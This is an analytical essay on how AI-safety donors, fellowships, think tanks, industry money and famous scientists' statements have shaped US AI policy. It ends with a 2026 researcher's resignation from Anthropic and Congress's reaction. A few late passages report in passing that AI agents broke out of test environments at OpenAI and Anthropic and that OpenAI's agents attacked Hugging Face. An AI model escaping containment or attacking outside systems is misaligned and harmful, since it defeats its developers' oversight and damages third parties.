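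Senate rules permit much of this. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, outside organisations may volunteer research and even legislative language, and senators may accept it, but senators may not direct an outside organisation to do the Senate's work. In practice, the difference is small. An aide who mentions that a draft would be useful hasn't directed the institute to write it, but the institute will probably send a draft anyway.

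### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, runs one of the best-known fellowships for placing AI specialists in government. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, earlier recruited staff for CSET, where he found it risky to hire technical people with no policy experience. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. Zwetsloot says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he ran the project independently even then. Horizon later became a separate organisation.

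Horizon selects fellows for its 2027 cohort through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants train part-time from January to March. In April and May they approach the offices they would like to join, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and nearly all find a place. Most placements last one year and can extend to two. Junior fellows get six months and can join only think tanks.

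Horizon also pays the fellows' salaries, which are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The host organisation directs and supervises all their work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

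A donor therefore cannot directly tell a fellow what to do. But Horizon's selectors have some influence over the kind of expert a senator can get for free, because the senator chooses from candidates the selectors have already picked.

The Senate sets two main conditions for fellows paid by outsiders. The supervising senator must be satisfied that the placement is mainly for the fellow's education and isn't just a way to get the office's work done. And if a single company, individual or industry provides most of the money, the fellow may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. The senator must publicly report the source and amount of the pay when the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. Fellows paid more than a threshold ($150,160 in 2025) must also disclose their own finances. Senior Horizon fellows have salaries above that threshold, but ordinary Horizon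 fellows don't.

Horizon's own case for the fellowship fits poorly with the Senate's first condition, that fellows are there mainly to learn. Zwetsloot argues that the government lacks technical staff and that fellows help meet the need. A fellow can do both, but an office with one AI specialist will surely rely on her expertise.

The second condition depends on what counts as an interest. If it means only a financial interest, a fellow whose salary comes mainly from an investor in an AI company should not work on AI bills. If it also covers causes the funder cares about, a foundation concerned about AI could never pay for an AI specialist to work on AI, and many ordinary science fellowships would break the rule too. The narrow reading is more workable, but it would still have been awkward for the first Horizon fellows, because Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested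 in Anthropic.

In the House, fellows may not do work that directly or indirectly benefits their sponsor, but nobody has to report who the sponsor is, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO is a watchdog group that also places fellows in Congress. Universities and non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to these staff and covers their employer's financial interests, but not those of the employer's donors.

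Compliance in the Senate was poor when POGO last checked. About 14% of the 442 reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 left out the source of the fellow's income. POGO also checked 230 Senate placements that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had arranged between 2008 and 2018, and found that only 30% of those fellows had submitted both required forms. The forms were on paper in a Senate office, so the public had to go there to read them.

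A complete form may still omit the original donor. POGO found fellows who correctly named a non-profit as their sponsor, although Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute had given money to its fellowship programme. A Horizon fellow could likewise comply fully by writing "Horizon", without disclosing Horizon's funding from Open Philanthropy.

### The controversy of 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three chief allies on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for two congressional committees that deal with AI, and at RAND and CSET.

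Open Philanthropy also supported several of the institutes that advised these offices. It gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which was almost all of CSET's funding. It gave smaller sums to the Center for a New American Security, and in 2023 it began making large gifts to RAND.

Open Philanthropy also had close links with AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who Open Philanthropy says recommended a $5.5 million gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny was a member of the trust that has a say in how Anthropic is run. Cruz wrote in 2024 that Matheny also sat on Horizon's board.

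Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a network devoted to catastrophic risk would draw legislators away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, agreed and said Congress would probably give AI only one burst of attention. Critics also said that licences would protect the leading companies from competition, because few others could afford to qualify. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their backers stood to gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

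Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not pursue policy goals, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. He added that it funded many people who didn't share its concerns, and called the suggestion of a financial motive misguided. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. The Senate offices that answered said their fellows worked under supervision or did little on AI.

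The reply about screening was incomplete. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also promised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular view. The passage about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's website by the time Politico reported. Early applicants could reasonably have read that passage as a hint, even if nobody scored their answers against it.

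The charge of crowding out looks weaker given what the senators did next. In May 2024 Heinrich, Rounds, Young and the majority leader published a roadmap for AI policy that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military AI spending and proposed no licensing system. Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law. The fellows may have changed details or kept a section on catastrophic risk in the text, but if donors funded them hoping for strict federal rules, the donors got very little of what they wanted.

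On the second charge, the two companies closest to Open Philanthropy disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Whether they would depends on how the rules are designed, because a company that needs a licence to build an advanced model faces a barrier just as it becomes a serious competitor.

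The complaint about secrecy is the hardest to answer, because a legislator who doesn't know that a witness, a think tank report and a colleague's aide all have the same funder will count them as three independent opinions. The people involved may have reached their views separately, but she should know about the shared funding so that she can ask whether they did.

The critics had fewer resources. Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held their own briefing for Congress on civil rights that September. Raji said the other side was far better organised.

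### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required the developers of the most powerful models to report their training and the results of safety tests to the government. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4. Cruz recounts Politico's report in his letter, along with RAND's reply that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. He adds that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made in his Senate testimony.

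The two accounts of RAND's role could both be true, since a recommendation can take the form of several pages of draft text. The order's match with Alstott's testimony suggests that RAND may have influenced it, but he testified less than six weeks before Biden signed it, when the White House had been working on it for months. Officials may already have intended to do some of what he recommended.

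In a September 2024 letter, Cruz asked RAND to explain its role, name the staff who had advised the government on the order and say which of them another organisation paid. He also accused the Biden administration of using AI safety as a cover for censorship. His questions about RAND are reasonable whether or not that is true. He described Matheny as a member of Anthropic's trust, which seems to have been out of date, because VentureBeat had reported in January that Matheny left at the end of 2023.

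Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND continued after the controversy. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates one gift to October 2023, the month of the order. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records another in May 2025.

| Date of gift | Amount | Use | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
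| 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, a graduate school, research on China and technology | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |

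These six gifts total $41 million. The biosecurity gift appears to be the one that Politico put at $10 million. RAND earns well over $300 million a year, mostly from the US government, so even the $30 million of 2023 was at most about a tenth of its income. RAND therefore depends much less on Open Philanthropy than CSET did. But Matheny could spend all of these gifts at his own discretion, unlike government contract money, so they probably had a larger effect on RAND's AI work than on its budget.

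On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up a new AI Safety Institute under Biden's order. They were concerned that the institute might fund outside organisations whose research was not transparent, and wrote that findings in AI safety "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from answering expert criticism. They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award grants, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). VentureBeat linked Congress's concern to a possible research partnership between NIST and RAND.

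The letter is better criticism than most because it addresses the quality of the research rather than the researchers' motives. Its signatories were not hostile to the subject either. One, Jay Obernolte, later introduced the FRONTIER Act.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. An institute that helps to write an executive order needs only the White House to agree, but the next president can cancel the order with a signature.

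### The fellowships since 2023

Horizon has grown to more than 100 fellows and alumni, and an ordinary fellow's salary has risen from $105,000 to $130,000. It is adding a senior fellowship for 2027, whose fellows will typically lead work or advise senior decision-makers. A separate rapid response fellowship sends experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible. Horizon also has an online career programme for people who want to move into AI policy. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises it to professors and mid-career professionals, among others.

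According to Horizon, over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Since it selects people who want such careers, some might have taken these jobs without the fellowship. Supporters can cite the figure to argue that a temporary subsidy has given the government permanent expertise, while critics can cite it to argue that a donor pays for a year or two and the taxpayer then pays for the rest of a career.

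Horizon's funding is broader than it was but still concentrated. It received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. The next two on the list, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them. Both manage charitable accounts for donors whose names need not appear in the filing, so Moskovitz and Tuna's total share may be considerably higher than 39%.

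The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Buchanan helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

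Georgetown University paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so no donor paid for his time in the White House. The newspaper also concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic's support for the policy is weak evidence of improper influence, because many national security officials with no connection to the company wanted the same limits.

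In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer gains personally if Anthropic's value rises, but the charity will have more to give to AI policy groups.

Congress could make such fellowships unnecessary by hiring its own experts, and Zwetsloot says he would welcome that. Congress's old Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is about ten times Horizon's average yearly grant income and a tiny part of federal spending, but few politicians want to argue for a bigger congressional staff.

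### Money from technology companies and investors

Industry and its investors use the same methods. POGO describes a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society and worked on a Senate energy bill that would probably have benefited the society's members. In AI, *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of the chief of staff in Biden's science office. Schmidt was a large investor in AI companies. In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to fund congressional staffers who worked on AI.

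The conflict-of-interest objection to Horizon's fellows applies more strongly to these arrangements, because Google sells AI and so has a direct financial interest in AI law, while Open Philanthropy's interest came through one donor's investment. In the companies' defence, Google's business is well known, whereas few people in Congress had heard of Open Philanthropy.

Investors also draft policy. A dinner club of technologists and politicians, which later received money from Peter Thiel's venture firm, helped draft and promote the 2024 law that forced the sale or ban of TikTok. The Daily Herald reports that the club's leader, Jacob Helberg, then began preparing an executive order with his associates. RAND did much the same work for Biden's order, but with backing from a charity instead of investors.

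Some think tanks that favour lighter AI rules have donors who would profit from them. The Searchlight Institute, which advises Democrats to move to the centre, has defended building data centres and argued for less AI regulation. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the institute's board, which it had not disclosed, included a major donor with a stake in the chip company Nvidia. Jacobin is a socialist magazine that opposes the institute's politics, but the shareholding is a matter of fact. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed California's SB 1047, has named Amazon, Google and the investment firm a16z among its corporate partners, but says they have no vote on its positions.

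The largest British example is the Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, which advises governments around the world. In 2025 journalists estimated that Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, had given or pledged it more than £250 million since 2021. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments, and the institute has pressed Britain to link its health records and use AI throughout its public services. The institute says it is intellectually independent. In 2023 it also proposed a national laboratory to test the safety of advanced AI, which had no obvious commercial value to Ellison.

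Smaller British institutes also have corporate donors. The Future Governance Forum lists Amazon UK and the data-centre operator Equinix among its funders for 2024–25, along with charities and a trade union. It says in *How we are funded* that its research is entirely independent.

The Tony Blair Institute looks worse by the standard that critics applied to CSET, because the company of its main donor, Ellison, sells the kind of system the institute recommends. But Blair believed in using technology to reform public services long before Ellison's gifts, so Ellison may have chosen the institute for the views it already held, just as Open Philanthropy chose CSET.

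### The regulatory-capture charge and the subpoenas

Regulatory capture happens when rules that should restrain an industry come to serve its leading companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Jack Clark of Anthropic had just published an essay about his fear of what AI might become.

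Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported that year exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a collection of state laws.

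Regulatory capture requires that a rule hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. The exemption is good evidence that California's law did not hurt start-ups more than Anthropic, and Google and Meta could afford to comply more easily than Anthropic could. Sacks had a better argument about the number of state laws, since a small company may need a lawyer just to find out which ones apply to it. Anthropic also benefits if customers see it as the responsible choice. A company can profit from a rule it sincerely believes in, so proof of a commercial advantage would not settle whether the rule is good.

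The same question applies to Sacks, who is a venture capitalist. By May 2026 he had left the White House job, and he and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). If an interest in the outcome discredits Anthropic's advice, it also discredits the advice Sacks and Zuckerberg gave.

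In 2025 OpenAI was in litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a conventional company. That year it subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised the change, including Encode, a small group that had campaigned for the California law. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, a watchdog with a tiny staff, received similar demands.

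OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that it was fair to ask who was funding the group. Calvin said Musk had no part in Encode's work. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask in that lawsuit whether Musk was secretly paying for the campaign against its restructuring, but the groups' messages with legislators about a state safety law were much less relevant. A large company can afford to answer a demand for such records, but a group with a handful of employees may have to stop its other work to do so. The groups could have avoided some of this trouble by publishing their donors' names from the start, though that would not have protected their correspondence.

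### When money changes the findings

Most policy research has a funder, so a grant alone is weak evidence of a donor's influence. Donors can affect what politicians hear in at least two ways. Their money can lead an institute to alter or suppress a conclusion, or it can pay for more people who already share their view. In the second case, politicians will hear one side more often even if every report is honest.

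Disclosure of funding is the first safeguard. Transparify, which began rating think tanks in 2014, gave them up to five stars for how much their websites revealed about their funding. An institute that named all its significant donors and the approximate sums could earn four or five stars, while one that listed names without sums earned two. Transparify has since stopped its regular ratings. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, has tracked American think tanks' funding since 2025, and the news site openDemocracy has graded British think tanks on disclosure.

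Groups that warn about AI differ greatly in how easily outsiders can trace their funding. Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants, so an outsider can list its gifts to RAND by amount and purpose. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute told Matsakis in 2023 that its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Americans for Responsible Innovation started with money from its co-founder Eric Gastfriend. Rethink Priorities funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy after receiving $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance, so a list of the institute's direct donors would have left out Open Philanthropy, the main source.

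Editorial control is the second safeguard. The Aspen Institute, which runs conferences and policy programmes, says in its *Statement of Standards* that it discloses all its donations and keeps the final say over what it publishes and who speaks at its events. Brookings publishes a list of donors every year and requires foreign funders to accept its principles on independent research. The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, refuses to take its primary funding from governments or companies, according to its *Funding principles*.

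Such promises are hard for outsiders to check. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank with money from Google and Eric Schmidt, parted with its research team on monopolies soon after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European fine on Google. Lynn blamed pressure from Google. New America said he had been uncooperative with colleagues, and Google denied any role. Whichever account is right, other researchers with the same donors could conclude that publishing criticism of them was risky.

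A result that goes against a funder's interest is stronger evidence of an institute's independence than any policy on its website. RAND's 2024 study of biological weapons found that the chatbots of the time gave planners of an attack no measurable help, which is not the result a donor worried about AI would have hoped for. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, has also called the beliefs of effective altruists a distraction for AI policy, and told VentureBeat that RAND is not built to push an ideological agenda. His public criticism is some further evidence of independence, although one dissenter in a large institute proves little about the rest of its staff.

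None of these checks can detect the second effect, in which a donor increases the number of honest researchers who hold views it likes. This effect would be easier to measure at RAND than at CSET, because RAND studied technology and security for decades before Open Philanthropy's gifts. A researcher could measure how often RAND's reports dealt with catastrophic AI risk before and after April 2023, and compare the change with that at similar institutes that didn't receive the money. ChatGPT appeared only five months before the first gift, so interest in the subject was rising everywhere, and only the difference between RAND's change and that of the other institutes could be attributed to the donor.

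## Prominent scientists and company insiders as witnesses

A scientist as famous as Geoffrey Hinton can reach a senator without a lobbyist or fellowship programme. Institutes have published most of the arguments he makes about AI, but politicians who would never read their reports will come to a meeting to hear him. Company insiders can get similar attention without being famous. In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher little known outside his field resigned from Anthropic, and within three days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action.

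### Why politicians listen to famous scientists

A legislator who can't judge a paper on neural networks can still rely on a Nobel Prize as a sign that other experts have examined a scientist's work and found it outstanding. An institute founded in 2023 has no comparable credential, however good its staff are.

Famous scientists also tend to look independent, since a professor or a retired researcher usually has no clients to please. Canadian officials rated the same text more highly when they thought academics had written it. But professors can be less independent than they look, because they may own shares, advise companies or run their own institutes.

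Scientists are most persuasive when they speak against their own interests or their life's work. Those who spent decades on neural networks have good reason to want the technology to turn out well, so they should raise false alarms less often than campaign groups do, which makes their warnings stronger evidence. But these warnings can also flatter the scientists who give them, because helping to create a technology that might end civilisation makes someone a more important historical figure than helping to create one with only everyday uses.

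Politicians also benefit, because appearing with a prominent witness can bring a senator a level of publicity that a think tank's report almost never will. After Hinton spoke at the Capitol in September 2026, news outlets in India, Greece and Bulgaria reported what he said.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton had been interested in AI for more than 40 years when he left Google in spring 2023 to talk about the technology's dangers, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. He said he wanted to speak without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had behaved responsibly. That made his warning more credible, because he had no quarrel with his employer. He was also 75, so he gave up less of a career than a younger researcher would have.

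Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, as Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* notes. The prize recognized his early work on neural networks, not his views on risk. He had already been giving the same warning about AI for more than a year, so the prize brought him a larger audience but no new evidence. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* reports his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades.

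Yoshua Bengio, who stayed at the University of Montreal, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 alongside Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio said that he and many colleagues had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within years or decades. This admission probably made him more credible, because legislators are more likely to believe someone whom events have forced to change his mind than someone who has always said the same thing.

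Bengio has since taken on more formal roles. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer kinds of AI. Officials now have a reason to consult him other than his fame. But he leads an organisation that needs money for safety research, so he looks slightly less independent than in 2023.

### Four joint statements

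Few scientists are famous enough to get a politician's attention alone, but lesser-known scientists can benefit from the reputations of famous ones by signing a joint statement with them. The organisers usually write a short text, privately recruit some well-known signers and publish it with their names at the top. A more specific demand commits each signer to more, but fewer people are willing to sign it.

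In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Common Dreams. Bengio signed, and so did Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that year. Hinton was still at Google and did not sign.

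No leading laboratory paused, but the letter did reach politicians. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament cited it when they called for a world summit on AI. They used it to show that the subject was urgent, but distanced themselves from its more alarmist passages and ignored its main request, a pause.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't call for any particular law, and people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

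Politicians have used this sentence far more than the longer letter. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, and ControlAI gives it to British parliamentarians. Sanders cited it at a public panel in the Capitol in April 2026 and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The sentence is useful to him because the company heads signed it and can't easily call a senator an alarmist for repeating it. They can still point out that they never agreed to his remedy.

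In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again made a specific demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

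The list of signatories shows a Republican that supporting a ban would not put him only among Democrats and academics. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligent system, and a prince's signature is no evidence of that. Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence the following September. Their bill resembles the statement, but Sanders had for some time been asking companies to stop, so the resemblance doesn't show that the signatures influenced him.

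A fourth joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in July 2026. That September, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, urging AI companies to slow down. The statement may have helped spread the phrase, but by then AI agents had broken out of test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave company heads their own reasons to talk about the pace of development.

### How much evidence a list of names contains

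Suppose ten scientists sign a warning, and a legislator thinks each is twice as likely to sign if the danger is real as if it is not. If they reached their views independently, she should multiply the ten ratios:

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

Ten signatures would raise an estimate of 5% to 98%. An increase that large should make her suspicious of the assumption that the signatures are independent.

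Suppose instead that all ten signed because the same paper convinced them. The paper might be just as convincing if it contained a mistake that none of them noticed. Once the first scientist has signed, the other nine are certain to sign in either case, so each of their signatures has a ratio of 1. The ten signatures together have a ratio of 2, and her estimate rises to only 9.5%.

As a general rule, she should ask how much more likely each new signature is if the danger is real than if it is not, given the signatures she has already seen. Most real lists fall between the extremes. The figures in the table are illustrative.

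| How the ten signers reached their view | Combined ratio | Her 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Each from separate evidence | 1,024 | 98% |
| In three groups, each with its own argument | 8 | 30% |
| From one argument, but each later signer checked it a little (ratio 1.1) | 4.7 | 20% |
| From one argument that nobody checked | 2 | 9.5% |

Many signers of AI statements know each other, read the same papers and have seen the same test results. A few arguments recur, mainly that developers do not know how to make a smarter-than-human system pursue the goals they intend. Scientists who disagree about much else may have examined that argument separately, which would make their agreement stronger evidence than one signature. A senator can check this by asking signers what persuaded them and whether they would have signed without it.

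Refusals to sign are also evidence. If a scientist would sign with probability 0.2 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it is not, his signature has a likelihood ratio of 2 and his refusal has one of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. One refusal is weak evidence, but many together can be strong. Ten independent signatures alone have a combined ratio of 1,024, but adding 40 independent refusals lowers it to about 9. A politician who began with a 5% probability that the danger is real would then move to about 33%. Organisers publish the names of those who signed but hardly ever say how many people they asked.

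A long list of respected names can still help. A politician who already worries about AI may keep quiet for fear that serious people will laugh at him, and the list can remove that fear without changing his estimate of the risk. ControlAI's experience suggests this matters, since its first ten signatures were the hardest to get.

### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a Cambridge-trained mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He also claimed that AI's own developers sincerely fear it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our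 lives'* (2026).

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months. Mills (2026) explains in *Scoop* that employees must stay six months before any of their stock becomes theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told her. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably kept their stock.

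Giving up the shares was a costly signal, and the timing made it stronger. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so the shares may well have been valuable, and Coxon had only two months left to wait for them. Someone who was merely tired of the job would probably have waited. Coxon must have cared more about leaving then, or about being able to say he had gained nothing, than about the shares. But this shows only that he meant what he said.

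He still owns shares in OpenAI. He has suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably reduce the shares' value, so his advice goes against that interest too. But a sceptic who thinks frightening claims attract investors could answer that he might still gain from making them.

News reports exaggerated how long he had been at Anthropic. Fortune's headline refers to three years at the company, and NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* describes a "three-year stint" there, but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. His account of how Anthropic's staff think is based on the four months he spent at the company.

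Coxon mainly offered testimony about what his colleagues believed. The headline of Mills's article calls him a whistleblower, though he did not reveal hidden misconduct, as whistleblowers usually do. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". A congressional investigator would therefore have had no secret test result or broken rule to look for.

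Some of his colleagues quickly confirmed that in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and NDTV quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low but feared a superintelligence that arose from AI improving itself. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

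These replies are strong evidence that some senior people at Anthropic hold such beliefs, because each man was reporting his own, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon had worked at the same company, with the same models and many of the same arguments, so a legislator who counted them as three independent experts would repeat the mistake in the last section's calculation. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, and two employees who agree may have hundreds of colleagues who said nothing.

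The replies did not quite match the original claim either. Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036, while Coxon had said the end of this decade. Coxon also soon qualified his warning. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. Yet he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. These positions are consistent if AI improves very fast, but someone who saw only the viral post would not have known that his warning depended on this.

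### Congress responds

Members of Congress reacted within hours. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, said Congress should "act with urgency". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had already co-sponsored a bill on shutting down dangerous systems, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

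The top Democrat on a congressional committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The member added that people who come in with such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

This is one person's opinion, but the member could speak more freely than colleagues who were commenting under their own names eight weeks before an election. The reaction also makes sense under the updating rule. Politicians hear many predictions of disaster, about budgets, trade deals and wars, and few come true. A member who has learned to expect false alarms will need more than a stranger's sincerity to change their mind. But someone giving an accurate warning of an extreme danger would sound the same, so a member following this rule would reject that warning too.

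The anonymous Democrat did support a select committee on AI, thinking it a waste for the member's own staff to learn the subject in detail when a committee could "do that work for me". So a legislator may back a proposal that campaigners want without believing their warning, and counting the members who favour a committee would overstate how many Coxon convinced.

Party leaders were divided. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI for all senators, while the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said an emergency session to regulate AI would let China win the race, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax". The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer,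 Emil Michael, publicly rejected Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone. Michael wasn't a neutral judge of what former Anthropic staff said, because he had earlier led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with the company, which was suing the department.

Coxon's post was probably only part of the reason for the response. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed break-outs of its own. At Sanders's panel in April, before these incidents, the AI researcher David Krueger had complained that three years of warnings had produced little response from government. The scientists' message had hardly changed since April, but legislators could now connect it with a recent example.

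### The Capitol briefing of 16 September

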